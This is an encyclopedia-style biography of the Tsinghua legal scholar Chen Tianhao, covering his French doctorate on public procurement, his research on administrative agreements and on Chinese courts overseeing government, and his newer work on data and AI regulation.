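# Chen Tianhao, Tsinghua scholar of administrative law and AI regulation

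## Education, academic posts and public roles

Chen Tianhao (陈天昊) is a Chinese legal scholar and a tenured associate professor at the School of Public Policy and Management of Tsinghua University in Beijing. His field is administrative law, which governs what public authorities may do and how people can challenge them. He studied it in China and France, and his early work dealt mainly with French law and with contracts between governments and private parties. More recently he has also written about regulating data, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, and he helped draft the Model AI Law, a proposed statute by Chinese scholars that has no legal force.

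Administrative lawyers can move into AI fairly directly, because much AI regulation consists of powers that statutes give government agencies. An agency may be able to require a filing before a company launches a service, license road tests of driverless cars, inspect companies or fine them. Applying these powers means working out which agency holds them, what procedure it must follow and what a company can do if the agency oversteps, which are the same questions administrative lawyers ask about building permits and pollution fines.

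Tsinghua University sorts Chen's publications into normative legal studies (what the law is and ought to be), socio-legal studies (how courts and agencies behave in practice) and digital law. The earliest listed normative title dates from 2013, the earliest socio-legal title from 2020 and the earliest digital law title from 2023, so he was already an established scholar when he began publishing on AI. His stated research interests now include AI legislation and the governance of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, though none of the listed publications has agents in its title.

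His work involves the courts through administrative litigation, meaning cases that challenge a public authority's official acts or failure to act. France has a separate system of administrative courts for most such cases, with the Conseil d'État at the top. In China the ordinary courts hear them, usually in specialised divisions, under a statute that dates from 1989. In his doctoral thesis, *Le droit des marchés publics en France et en Chine* (2017), Chen cites article 12 of the 1989 text, under which courts had to turn away suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

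Chinese administrative law has also changed a good deal while Chen's teachers and colleagues built up the subject. In Pekingnology's *Jiang Ming'an*, the senior scholar of that name describes a move away from one-sided coercion and towards participation. He says agencies still regulate, but also use guidance and administrative agreements, which are contracts that a public authority makes to carry out its public tasks. He adds that officials used to put speed and efficiency first and now pay more attention to due process. Jiang wants the law to restrain the state, and his account describes a trend more than a finished result. It helps explain why a young lawyer would specialise in administrative agreements, as Chen did.

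### Training in China and France

Chen earned a bachelor's degree in law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, where he studied from 2005 to 2009. He stayed there for a master's in constitutional and administrative law from 2009 to 2012. In the last year of that degree, 2011-2012, he also completed an M2 in public law at the University of Strasbourg. The M2 is the second year of a French master's and the normal route to a doctorate.

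Chen then studied for a doctorate, again in public law, at the University of Bordeaux from 2013 to 2017. His thesis, which he defended on 13 October 2017, compared French and Chinese law on public procurement, the buying of goods, works and services by public authorities. His supervisors were Frédérique Rueda, a professor of public law at Bordeaux, and Banggui Jin, who taught public law at Aix-Marseille. Marion Ubaud-Bergeron of Montpellier and Willy Zimmer of Strasbourg were the rapporteurs, the examiners who report on a French thesis before the defence. Jean-François Brisson of Bordeaux, Jean-Bernard Auby of Sciences Po in Paris and the two supervisors made up the rest of the jury.

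In his acknowledgements, Chen thanks the China Scholarship Council, the state body that funds Chinese students abroad, and the French foreign ministry for grants that supported his doctoral research. Tsinghua identifies the French grant as an Eiffel scholarship, which the ministry awards to outstanding foreign students. Because Chen links the grant to his doctoral research, he most likely received it for his years in Bordeaux rather than his earlier year in Strasbourg. His research centre in Bordeaux, CERCCLE, and the university's doctoral school also paid for him to attend conferences in Beijing and Paris.

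Before he received his doctorate, Chen kept up his contacts in China, including at Tsinghua. In the same acknowledgements, he thanks the professors Yu An, Zhang Li and Wang Wei for receiving him at Tsinghua and the China University of Political Science and Law, and for the chance to speak at international conferences they organised on procurement and public-private partnerships.

From early on, Chen also translated and explained French law for Chinese readers. An older Tsinghua University list of his writings includes a 2014 translation of an essay by Auby on French administrative law in comparative perspective, three years before Auby sat on his jury. Chen wrote the chapter on French administrative law for a 2015 volume covering five countries, edited by Ying Songnian, a senior figure in the field in China. His longest translation, at 120,000 words, is of the French Code of Administrative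 Justice, which sets the rules for France's administrative courts. It appeared in 2018 in a collection of Chinese and foreign administrative procedure laws edited by He Haibo. After returning to China, Chen continued to write about France, publishing articles on the governance of its universities (2019) and the codification of its administrative law (2021).

### Posts at Tsinghua

Tsinghua University does not give the year Chen joined or his first rank there. He was teaching there by 2019, when he won a first prize in its competition for young teachers. He had defended his thesis in late 2017, which suggests he was appointed between those dates, though he could have taken up a post shortly before his defence.

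He is now a tenured associate professor and doctoral supervisor. He also directs the school's Center for Law and Governance and is deputy director of the Institute for Government Management and Innovation. Both posts combine law and public management, as does his wider work, since he is based among policy scholars rather than in Tsinghua's law school. He teaches public law in the Master of Public Administration programme, a professional degree for people in or near government. His undergraduate course, "Digital Governance: Law, Policy, and Practice", draws on his newer research.

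Chen has led key and youth projects funded by the National Social Science Fund, the main state fund for the social sciences. He has also led a project under the national programme for high-end think tanks and research funded by a young-talent programme of the China Association for Science and Technology. This mix is typical of Chinese policy schools, where professors' jobs include both academic research and writing advice for officials.

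Chen's link to the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), Tsinghua's best-known body for AI policy, is looser than these posts. Tsinghua University's *CHEN Tianhao*, an entry on the institute's website, lists him among its people. It gives his posts at the school but no title or task at the institute, so he can safely be described only as "affiliated" with it.

The university approved the institute in April 2020. According to I-AIIG's *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University*, the institute studies the theory and policy of global AI governance and aims to give intellectual support to China's part in that field. It hosts an annual international forum, and its partners include the United Nations Development Programme, the International Telecommunication Union and the Technical University of Munich. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner,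 chairs its academic committee.

The institute's head is Xue Lan, a specialist in science and technology policy and the clearest connection between the institute and Chen's school. According to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue held senior posts at the School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, the last as dean. He now chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance. Given this overlap, it would be natural for a member of the school who writes on AI law to appear on the institute's list without holding a separate job there.

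Much of the institute's public activity is diplomatic. In July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Later that month, more than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society attended I-AIIG's forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to the institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). A session in New York followed in September, during the UN General Assembly. Chen's publications on technology, by contrast, mostly concern the rules that Chinese agencies apply to companies at home. Tsinghua lists no post for him at its other centres with an interest in AI policy, such as the Center for International Security and Strategy.

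### Roles close to law-making

Tsinghua lists outside roles for Chen in bodies where legal scholars meet judges, officials and one another. These bodies can carry academic opinion to the people who draft laws, but none of the roles gives him a vote on legislation.

He sits on the councils of two research associations of the China Law Society, the official national organisation for legal scholars and practitioners. One covers administrative law, the subject of his older work, and the other covers cyber and information law, which is closer to his newer work. Such associations hold conferences where specialists discuss current reforms. A council seat is a sign of standing in the field, but weak evidence of influence on any particular statute.

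The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, chose Chen for the fourth cohort of its "Legal Research Scholars", a programme that connects academics with the court's own research. This is probably his most useful outside connection, because he studies how courts oversee government and the programme gives him some contact with the court. He does research in this role and does not decide cases.

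The China Zhi Gong Party (中国致公党), in which Chen has a role, is one of the eight minor parties that China permits alongside the Communist Party. These parties accept the Communist Party's leadership and do not compete with it for power. They advise, send members to consultative bodies and comment on policy. The Zhi Gong Party began among Chinese communities overseas and still recruits largely from people who have returned from abroad or have family or professional ties there. Chen, a lawyer with a French doctorate, fits that description.

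Tsinghua calls Chen a member of the party's "16th Central Committee for the Rule of Law". The number almost certainly refers to the party's 16th Central Committee, its national leadership since the congress of December 2022. The rule-of-law committee would then be a specialist group under that leadership, and Chen would advise the party on legal questions rather than be one of its national leaders.

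Chinese academics often write internal reports, which are short, unpublished policy papers for officials. Tsinghua University says that officials at national, provincial and ministerial level have adopted or endorsed reports by Chen. The claim is plausible for a scholar in his position, but the university names no report or resulting policy, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference his advice made.

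Chen also joined the Model AI Law project for versions 2.0 (April 2024) and 3.0 (June 2025), as one of many contributors. DigiChina called the first version an "unofficial scholars' draft" in an editor's note to *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

### Prizes and public comment

Chen's teaching prizes are unusually prominent for a research professor. He won first prize in the liberal arts category of Tsinghua's 2019 teaching competition and a first prize in the equivalent Beijing-wide contest. Tsinghua also gave him its annual award for teaching excellence in 2019 and 2021. For research, he has received the second Ying Songnian Award for achievements in administrative law, named after the editor of the 2015 volume, a second prize in the Fangde Rule of Law Research Award, and best-paper prizes at two conferences. He was also nominated for the Dong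 Biwu prize for young legal scholars.

Journalists mostly ask him to explain new rules. The state news agency Xinhua interviewed him in June 2024 and June 2025 about the revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, under which police can fine or briefly detain people for offences too minor for a criminal trial. The first interview dealt with how administrative and criminal penalties fit together, a classic problem in his field, and the second with how the revised law addresses security risks from cyberspace and new technologies.

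In 2023 Chen spoke to the magazine *Caixin Weekly* and the newspaper *Legal Daily* about ethics review in science and technology, on which ten government departments had jointly issued trial measures. His comments to *Caixin* concerned how to put such review into practice. That autumn he published a commentary in *Legal Weekly* on the appeal and hidden worries of a "digital utopia". Within two months of that commentary, he also published pieces in the trade papers *China Bidding* and *China Government Procurement News*.

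## Government contracts in France and China

Both trade papers Chen wrote for in 2023 cover public procurement, the field he began in. A government that buys buses or a cleaning service can look only for the best offer. It can also use the contract to create jobs, cut pollution or help national industry, but then it may pay more or turn good suppliers away. In his Bordeaux thesis, *Le droit des marchés publics en France et en Chine* (2017), Chen asks how France and China reconcile these two uses of public money and whether their methods are converging.

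Chen finds that both countries have opened government purchasing to competition and also use it to pursue policy goals, but that they settle conflicts between competition and policy goals differently. He concludes that the Chinese method has its own legitimacy and that, as things stand, nobody can expect China to replace it with the French one.

The comparison covers the rules for awarding contracts as they stood after France's 2015-2016 reform and a 2015 Chinese implementing regulation. Chen leaves out defence contracts because both countries keep them largely opaque. He also leaves out public-private partnerships, in which a company typically finances and runs a public facility. China's rules on these were still unsettled, with the Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission both claiming the power to regulate them.

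### Liberalisation and strategic use

Procurement scholars usually separate primary policies, which aim to save public money, from secondary policies, which pursue wider social, environmental or industrial goals. Sue Arrowsmith and Peter Kunzlik prefer to call the second group "horizontal" policies, because "secondary" suggests they matter less. Peter-Armin Trepte adds a third category for international trade policy.

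Chen rejects both revisions. He argues that governments do not give all these aims equal weight and that the balance shifts with time and place, so "horizontal" would at best be accurate temporarily. He objects that the three-part scheme still sorts policies by their purpose, which does not show where they conflict. For example, saving money and opening a market to foreign suppliers are different goals, but a buyer serves both in much the same way, by advertising the contract and inviting competing bids.

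He therefore examines how the rules affect competition. He uses "liberalisation" to mean the rules on publicity and competitive bidding, which create artificial competition modelled on private markets. "Strategic use" refers to measures that intervene in this competition to serve a public policy, such as reserving contracts for small firms. Liberalisation comes partly from domestic control of public spending, which aims for low prices, honest officials and adequate quality. It also comes from international agreements that open procurement to foreign suppliers, such as EU law and the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which China was negotiating to join.

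This classification makes it easier to see where two rules conflict, but it groups very different measures together. A bonus for energy-saving equipment and a ban on imports both interfere with competition, but a foreign manufacturer can earn the bonus by improving its product, while it can do little about the ban short of moving production.

Chen's way of comparing legal systems also affects what he finds. He starts from a single legal institution, procurement law, and asks what jobs it does in each country, a method he calls "meso-comparison". Comparative lawyers often start instead from a problem that several countries share and ask how each one solves it. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, who wrote a standard textbook on this approach, expected countries to reach similar results and advised scholars who found great differences to check their work. Chen thinks this pushes researchers towards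 finding convergence.

Chen says he wants to stay alert to differences between the two countries, partly because he thinks Chinese legal scholars have admired Western law too uncritically. This may have influenced the differences he reports, although he also documents a good deal of similarity.

### Preferences for national products

The contrast is clearest in rules that favour national products. Before China had a procurement statute, a 1999 order forbade agencies to buy foreign goods, works or services without special permission. The Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, kept the preference. An agency may import a product only if it cannot get a Chinese one, or cannot get one in China on reasonable commercial terms. Even then, the finance authorities must approve the purchase. Chen cites a deputy finance minister who said in 2013 that such approvals made up about 3% of all procurement.

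He points out in a footnote to his conclusion that the rule is less strict than it sounds. It restricts imported products but lets foreign companies bid, and it does not apply to products made in China, however much of their value comes from abroad.

In 2006 and 2007 China added a stronger preference for products of "national innovation". A manufacturer applied to its provincial science and technology department, and the national ministry then examined the application again. Among other conditions, a Chinese company had to own the brand and hold the intellectual property in China, and the technology had to lead the world in its category. Approved products went into an official catalogue.

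Chen explains that an agency could add 4% to 8% to the technical score of a product listed in the catalogue. Some listed products were of vital importance but not yet ready to compete on the market, and an agency that wanted one had to give the contract directly to its maker. Chen calls this "fictitious competition" because the purchase still came under procurement law but nobody competed for it.

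A French buyer could not award points for national origin, because EU law forbids discrimination against suppliers from other member states. The courts took much longer to decide what buyers could do to pursue other policy aims. In *Beentjes* (1988), the European Court of Justice accepted in principle a condition about hiring the long-term unemployed, provided the buyer announced it in advance and it did not discriminate against foreign bidders. French judges were stricter and applied an unwritten principle of neutrality, under which a public contract should serve only to get the best purchase at the best cost. In 1999, for example, a court in Strasbourg rejected a criterion on jobs for disadvantaged people in a cleaning and sweeping contract because it found no link between the criterion and the work.

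The Conseil d'État changed its position in 2013, in a case about the département of Isère. It held that a buyer could score bids on what they offered people on job-integration schemes, provided such people could do at least part of the work. Chen stresses the limits on this freedom. The criterion counted for 15% of the total mark, which the court thought reasonable, and the buyer had to be able to assess it objectively. The 2015 reform loosened the required link further, so that a criterion could concern any stage of a product's life, including its manufacture. This allowed French buyers to reward a cleaner production process, though they still could not favour a product because it was French.

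The two countries also treat small firms differently. China told agencies to reserve at least 30% of their procurement budgets for small and medium-sized firms, and to deduct 6% to 10% from the smallest firms' prices when comparing bids. With a 6% deduction, a small firm's bid of 105 counts as 98.7 and beats a large firm's bid of 100 on price, though the agency still pays 105. In 2007, France's Conseil d'État rejected a preference based on company size because size is not always relevant to the contract.

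Chen sees two ways of dividing power behind these rules. In France, each buyer chooses its own aims from a set of legal tools, and the administrative courts protect competition. He calls this a "structural" balance. In China, the central government decides which aims matter and how far competition must give way to them, using ministerial orders, budget quotas and catalogues. This balance is "voluntarist", meaning it depends on political will.

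France once tried a method closer to China's. In 1959 it created a central commission to fit public purchasing into national economic policy, but ministries disagreed about the aims and local authorities had their own. After 2000 it increasingly left the choice to individual buyers. China had a similar problem when local governments began using procurement to protect local firms, and it responded by centralising further. The 2015 regulation made the finance ministry responsible for setting purchasing policy in consultation with other ministries.

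### Why Chen considers the Chinese method legitimate

A difference between two systems does not show that either is legitimate. Chen offers two further grounds, one concerning the courts and the other the constitution.

The French method depends on judges who can decide, on the facts of a dispute, whether a buyer has distorted competition. In China, finance departments dominate procurement disputes and courts seldom intervene effectively. Chen adds that Chinese courts' powers resemble those of a French court hearing a *recours pour excès de pouvoir*, an action in which a judge can annul an unlawful official decision. He thinks these powers are too limited to settle procurement disputes satisfactorily. If China gave its buyers the freedoms French buyers have, but without courts like France's, little would stop them from abusing those freedoms.

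This is a good reason not to copy the French rules on their own. It is a weaker defence of the present system, because one could equally conclude that China should strengthen its courts.

The argument therefore rests mainly on the constitution. Chen Tianhao draws on Chen Duanhong, a law professor at Peking University who reads China's 1982 constitution as a "constitution of survival", the product of a long struggle to save the nation and make it strong. On this reading, its first rule is that the Chinese people are under the leadership of the Communist Party. The others are the socialist system, democratic centralism (state bodies work together under a single central leadership), the task of modernising the country and, in last place, the protection of basic rights. Central control over procurement and a preference for national industry then follow from the constitution. Competition becomes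 one of several values, and the government may trade it off against the others.

Gao Quanxi of Shanghai Jiao Tong University finds a slow movement towards liberalism in the same document. He points to amendments that replaced the planned economy with a socialist market economy in 1993 and later added the rule of law, private property and human rights. Chen takes this view seriously but expects any such change to be difficult and slow, so he bases his conclusion on the statist reading, at least for the medium term.

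The argument gives the Chinese method a kind of legitimacy, since the method fits the Chinese legal order on one contested reading of the constitution. It does not show that the method treats suppliers fairly or gets good value for public money. Elsewhere in the thesis, Chen makes a broader moral case for state intervention. He answers Friedrich Hayek's distrust of government planning with Amartya Sen's idea of substantive freedom, the real ability to choose a life one has reason to value, which may require public support. But this reasoning supports the strategic use of government contracts in general, including a French job-integration criterion at least as well as a Chinese import restriction.

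The claim that China cannot be made to change its method also looks too strong. The innovation preferences are among the clearest examples of that method, and by Chen's account China abolished them in 2011 under severe international pressure. He also reports that negotiations over the World Trade Organization agreement led China in 2014 to drop its blanket exclusion of state-owned enterprises from procurement rules. He considers outside pressure much less important than China's own legal order. Still, China made both concessions without amending its constitution, so individual rules can evidently change considerably within the existing constitution.

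According to the French abstract of *Le droit des marchés publics en France et en Chine*, convergence on the French method is impossible "en l'état actuel" (in the present state of things). In his conclusion, Chen expects convergence to become easier if liberal ideas become more fully established in the constitution.

### Administrative agreements

Chen doubted that China could adopt French methods of balancing procurement aims, but he thought it had already borrowed heavily from another part of French contract law. In 2016 he published an article in the *Revue française de droit administratif* on the French "genes" of Chinese administrative contract law. He cites it in the thesis to support the claim that French theory has deeply influenced Chinese administrative law since the 1990s.

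The two positions are compatible. Chen accepts William Twining's view that law changes when another country borrows it, because lawyers there reinterpret it to suit local needs. Chinese lawyers could thus borrow a French theory of contracts without adopting the courts that apply it in France.

French law treats a public authority somewhat differently from a private party to a contract. The authority can, for instance, end an administrative contract early in the public interest, though it normally has to compensate the other side. Chen explained the origins of this system to Chinese readers in a 2015 article whose title places it "between public service and market competition". In 2018 he published on French disputes over public-private partnerships, the contracts he had left out of his thesis.

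In 2015, China's revised Administrative Litigation Law expressly allowed private parties to sue over administrative agreements. The law mentions concessions and agreements on compensation for expropriated land and housing but leaves the category open, so courts had to decide which other government contracts counted as administrative agreements. This classification affects whether a case proceeds as administrative or civil litigation and which rules apply. According to Tsinghua University, Chen published two articles on these agreements in 2019, one in *China Legal Science* on their identification and boundaries and another on the principle of equality in them.

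His later articles deal with what happens after an agreement is made. In 2020 he wrote about how to review an agreement's legality and how lawsuits over it are structured. Tsinghua University lists two more articles for 2022, one on ancillary obligations, the secondary duties that accompany the main bargain, and one on modification and termination. Termination is especially difficult in this area because an authority may have a sound public reason for leaving a contract, such as a change in planning policy, while a private company that did the same would simply be in breach.

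The 2020 article on lawsuits starts from a dispute between "act theory" and "relationship theory". If a city cancels a company's concession to run a water plant, under act theory the court reviews the cancellation as an official act and asks whether the city had the power to cancel, followed the right procedure and had enough evidence. Under relationship theory, the court examines the whole contract and also considers whether the company met its obligations, what each party owes and whether the agreement should continue.

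Act theory fits the design of Chinese administrative litigation and keeps the court focused on the abuse of public power, but a ruling against the cancellation may leave the parties still arguing about money and performance. Relationship theory lets a court settle the whole dispute at once, but judges may treat a public power as an ordinary contractual right and check its legality less carefully.

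Chen's title refers to "improvement" of the litigation system and does not commit him to either theory. His earlier work suggests he would want courts to do more than review single acts. In the thesis, he criticised Chinese courts' powers in procurement cases as too close to simple annulment. He also quoted the French scholar Jean Sirinelli, who thought French judges could safely accept social criteria because they had gained the power to keep a contract going where necessary. The subtitle of his 2018 article on French partnerships, "between the legality and stability of agreements", reflects the same concern. This work points only tentatively towards relationship theory, because the thesis deals with how authorities award contracts. Chen could consistently favour a stricter review of official acts once a contract is under way.

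## Studies of how courts oversee government

In his thesis, Chen wrote that Chinese courts seldom intervene effectively in procurement disputes. Reading statutes cannot settle a claim like this about how judges and officials behave. In 2020 he began testing such claims against court records, pollution figures and interviews. He co-wrote all of these studies and is the first-named author of each.

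Chen's co-authors share credit for the statistics and for the theory of how courts behave. Yu Xiaohong, a political scientist at Tsinghua, published on the "strategic obedience" of Chinese courts in 2014, ten years before she and Chen described judges as strategic. Shao Jianshu co-wrote Chen's first statistical study and later helped with the data and regressions for another. Xu Wei, a doctoral candidate at Chen's school, co-wrote all three English-language articles.

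### Agency heads in court

Since 2015, China's Administrative Litigation Law has required an agency's leader to appear in court when someone sues the agency. A leader who cannot attend may send an employee. Agencies had tended to stay away from hearings, which left plaintiffs dissatisfied, and around 2000 some courts in Shaanxi and Jiangsu began asking leaders to come. The central authorities took up the idea in 2006 and 2007. They hoped leaders would learn some law and disputes would end sooner, since a leader can change what the agency does.

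The Supreme People's Court later specified that deputies count as persons in charge, as do officials who manage the disputed act. They should attend if a case involves a major public interest, attracts wide publicity or could set off mass unrest, or if the court asks in writing. When they attend, they are supposed to take part in the argument.

This reform brings local officials into court, whereas other court reforms of the period tried to keep them away from judges, for instance by moving cases to railway courts that answered to the provincial high courts. In *Administrative Litigation in China*, Chen, Xu and Yu (2024) examined whether it works. They collected 1,551 cases against district governments in Beijing from 2015 to 2018, all heard by one court, and interviewed 11 judges, five lawyers, three officials and one plaintiff there. They chose Beijing because it is rich and its courts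 are relatively open, so a reform that fails there will probably fail elsewhere too.

Chief officials appeared in only 62 of the cases, or 4%. Nearly three quarters of the appearances fell in the last three months of the year, when the government evaluates its officials and counts their court appearances. In Daxing district, leaders appeared two or three times a year from 2010 to 2019, however many suits the district faced, because that was the quota. One judge said the officials who came "simply read a prepared statement at the end of the trial".

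The main result is that plaintiffs were more likely to appeal or sue again over the same issue when a chief official had appeared. Chen and colleagues put the increase at 5.08 times, which is a ratio of odds. If half of plaintiffs would otherwise have continued the dispute, this ratio implies that about 84% did so after an official appeared. The evidence for an increase is strong, but the figure of five is not well supported because the estimate is imprecise and depends on the model. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 14.6, and the ratio drops to 2.4 if the model leaves out changes over time, or to 3.0 if it leaves out differences between districts.

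It is less clear whether the officials caused the increase. The Supreme People's Court tells leaders to attend the most contentious cases, and plaintiffs in those cases may be more likely to appeal regardless of who attends. The model adjusts for the type of case, the number of plaintiffs and whether they had lawyers, but it has no direct measure of how contentious a dispute was. The year-end rush of appearances slightly strengthens the case for a causal effect, since it suggests that officials often picked cases to fill a quota.

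The interviews suggest a plausible mechanism. Judges said that plaintiffs were excited to meet a leader and expected a better result, but the leader then said little or nothing. The plaintiffs wanted money, such as higher compensation for their land. One official described appearances as mostly a way to satisfy plaintiffs' "emotional needs". The study includes only one plaintiff's own account, so most of what it reports about plaintiffs' motives comes from judges.

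Agencies did not visibly change either. The number of suits and the share that plaintiffs won followed no consistent trend after an appearance. In three of Beijing's 16 districts, both fell slightly for a single quarter.

Chen, Xu and Yu also found that an official's presence had no significant effect on who won, and they conclude that the court ruled impartially. Their sample of 62 appearances is too small to support that conclusion, since the estimate is compatible with plaintiffs' odds of winning falling by three quarters or tripling. Their other evidence points away from impartiality, as younger officials with careers ahead of them won more often than colleagues whose careers were ending. A court leader explained that the court relies on the government's support and must not make officials "lose face". However, this comparison is weak evidence at best, because it covers only 33 officials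 and doesn't adjust for other factors.

In 28,805 judgments from across China in which a chief official appeared, however, plaintiffs won 43.1% of the time, compared with a national rate of 12.9%. The paper leaves the gap unexplained, pending later research, and it may only reflect which cases officials attend. But some judges outside Beijing did use the hearings to put pressure on agencies. One in Qinghai questioned leaders directly to signal that he would rule against them, and found agencies much more willing to negotiate afterwards. In a survey of 300 administrative judges in Henan, 26% thought the system resolved disputes effectively, while 45% thought it calmed plaintiffs down without resolving disputes effectively.

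Chen and his co-authors conclude that China would do better to rely on legal rules than on personal attention from leaders. They think citizens now know their rights too well for a meeting to satisfy them, and that courts have gained some strength. Zhang and Liu (2025) support the second point in *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*. Using more than 1.6 million judicial documents, they found that courts accepted 79% more administrative cases in 2020 than in 2014 and had become a more significant check on government.

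### Prosecutors against agencies

Plaintiffs often withdraw a suit once the agency gives them what they want, so court judgments understate what litigation achieves. Chen's work on public interest litigation deals with this kind of pressure on agencies outside the courtroom.

An ordinary suit needs a plaintiff with a stake in the matter, so if an environmental agency lets factories pollute a river, there may be nobody who can sue. China lets prosecutors sue in such cases. A prosecutor who finds that an agency has broken the law or failed to act investigates, then sends the agency a formal "procuratorial suggestion" to do its job. If the agency still does not, the prosecutor can take it to court. China piloted the system from 2015 and formally adopted it in 2017.

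Chen, Shao and Wang (2020) found in *檢察行政公益訴訟制度的效果檢驗與完善路徑* that administrative public interest litigation by procuratorates significantly reduced discharges of industrial wastewater during the pilot. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that a policy reached with the change over the same period in places it did not. If discharges fell by 10% in pilot areas and by 4% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the policy would be a reduction of six percentage points. The paper also discusses how to improve the system.

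The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. This is a strong assumption, because the central government also started sending environmental inspectors to the provinces during those years. If the inspectors pressed harder in the pilot areas, they may have caused some of the improvement.

A fall in pollution also does not show why agencies changed their behaviour. Chen returned to this question with Sheng Yu, Xu and Yu in *Judicializing Public Interests* (2024). Many scholars of public administration think that judicial review creates hostility between judges and officials and makes agencies perform worse, while others think the relationship can be constructive. *Judicializing Public Interests* uses environmental cases to propose a mechanism called "bargaining in the shadow of judicial review", through which a court can influence an agency without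 hearing the case. An agency that expects a prosecutor to sue negotiates, and improves its performance in return for the prosecutor dropping the matter.

China Daily's *Public interest lawsuits clean up bad governance* (2026) reports that more than 90% of such cases are resolved before trial. Bargaining by agencies could explain this, but so could prosecutors choosing easy targets or accepting promises on paper. The figure therefore cannot confirm the bargaining theory without evidence that performance improved.

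More tellingly, the effect was stronger in regions where the public worries more about the environment, and weaker where higher levels of government already pay more attention to it. The second result suggests that prosecutors make up for weak supervision from above. An obvious rival explanation is that local officials care little about judges and respond mainly because a lawsuit embarrasses them in front of their superiors, but then lawsuits should work best where those superiors care about pollution. The weaker effect could also mean that closely supervised agencies had less left to improve.

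Chen and his 2020 co-authors credited much of the system's success to its "state-centred" design, in which state prosecutors, not private groups, bring the cases. They wanted more public participation, but thought it more important to give local courts and prosecutors more independence from local governments and more authority over them. They proposed doing this by strengthening national supervision to offset local ties. Wang's *Embedded supervision* (2024) likewise questions the common view that legal institutions with little autonomy must be weak challengers of government. This is closer to the position of Chen and his co-authors than their call for independence might suggest, since they want prosecutors to be independent of the city government but do not propose making them independent of the state.

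On 6 November 2026, the standing committee of China's national legislature passed a 53-article law dedicated to public interest litigation by prosecutors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Liu and Sun (2026), in *公益司法保护迎来专门法 守护你我利益*. The law, published by Xinhua as *中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法* (2026), lists ten fields in which prosecutors can sue agencies, from pollution and food safety to telecom fraud. It forbids prosecutors to interfere with agencies' lawful work or take it over, which leaves them to press agencies to act. If an agency refuses to cooperate with an investigation, prosecutors may report it to its superiors.

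The law does less to secure the independence that Chen and his co-authors wanted. Prosecutors in the agency's area handle the case, and a suit normally starts in the lowest-level court there. These prosecutors and courts have the closest ties to the government they are supposed to check.

### Intellectual property courts

In *我国知识产权法院的治理实效与制度逻辑* (2023), Chen and his co-author Su Yipo applied the same statistical method to the specialised intellectual property courts that China set up at the end of 2014. These courts mostly settle disputes between companies, so Chen and Su look beyond how judges restrain officials and ask whether a court can help to govern an economy.

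Using data on listed companies from 2011 to 2020, they found that the new courts significantly promoted corporate innovation. They attribute this to the courts resolving disputes more efficiently and issuing judgments that gave companies clearer rules. Wan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judicial institution and innovation*, later found a similar effect at the city level, with the reform raising the number of invention patents by 22.6%. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies face the difficulty that the first courts opened in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where innovation might have grown faster than elsewhere anyway.

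Chen and Su attribute the courts' performance to their newness. A new organisation has to justify its existence, so these courts worked to satisfy the authorities above them and to compete with one another, which pushed them to decide faster and write better judgments. The same two pressures could do harm later. They may interact in ways that make the courts' priorities shift irregularly, and the strain of competition on the courts' resources may draw them back into the ordinary court system.

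### Courts as a source of policy information

Chen, Xu and Zhao (2024) argue in *The Court as a Policy Information Discoverer* that local courts learn things about new industries that governments need to know and struggle to find out. The article's cases concern platform liability, privacy and data ownership. Earlier research on courts and policy had mostly looked at constitutional and supreme courts, which shape policy from the top by interpreting the law. Chen and his co-authors instead study local courts, which don't decide national policy but hear a great many disputes.

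They divide the process into three steps. In a hypothetical case, a small company copies a large shopping platform's sales statistics and sells them to shopkeepers, and the platform sues.

The first step is "collecting" information. A ministry drafting rules on data would probably consult the platform and might never hear of the small company. A court has to hear both, and anyone with a claim can sue, which helps correct for one-sided information.

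In "scanning", which comes next, judges see many disputes over copied data, some of them extreme. These might range from copying a few public prices to taking a platform's whole database. The extreme cases help policymakers see where a rule should stop applying, which is hard to work out in advance for a type of business that barely existed a few years ago.

The last step is "extracting". The platform says it owns the data, and the small company says nobody does. The judge has to test both claims against evidence and reach a workable decision. The court might let the platform protect the statistics it compiled but give it no ownership of the shopkeepers' underlying records. A legislator without a workable option could adopt that distinction as a general rule.

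Chen and colleagues base the argument on six cases and on interviews with 14 judges, 11 government officials and three legislators between July 2020 and January 2021. This evidence is enough to show how the process can work, but not how often it does or how many policies would have turned out differently without it. Half of the interviewees were judges, who have some reason to think well of their courts' contribution.

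Courts are also a biased source. They see only disputes that somebody thought worth suing over, usually after the harm is done. A user who loses a trivial sum to an unfair platform rarely goes to court, even if millions of others lose the same amount. In the chief officials study, the court leader who spoke of saving officials' face said that most of the court's work depends on government support. A court in that position may be slow to report that a company its city is promoting has become a problem.

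## Work on data, autonomous driving and AI law

Chen was interested in technology before he published on it. In 2020, he and his co-authors began the interviews for their study of courts and new industries. He first published and spoke to journalists about technology rules in 2023, the year China issued its first measures on generative AI. He then joined the group that drafts the Model AI Law, and in 2025 he wrote about self-driving cars.

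### Ethics review and financial data

In 2023, Chen gave interviews on ethics review, a system in which a committee examines sensitive research projects before they go ahead. According to Tsinghua University, he discussed the subject in *Caixin Weekly* that June in terms of "responsible innovation", the idea that developers of a technology should consider its effects on society while they can still change the design.

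China has since applied this kind of review directly to AI, through ethics review measures that took effect in March 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Most AI projects go to an ethics committee inside the organisation that runs them. Some riskier projects, such as systems that can influence human behaviour, may also need a review by outside experts. An internal committee knows the project better, but its members work for the organisation that wants the project to succeed.

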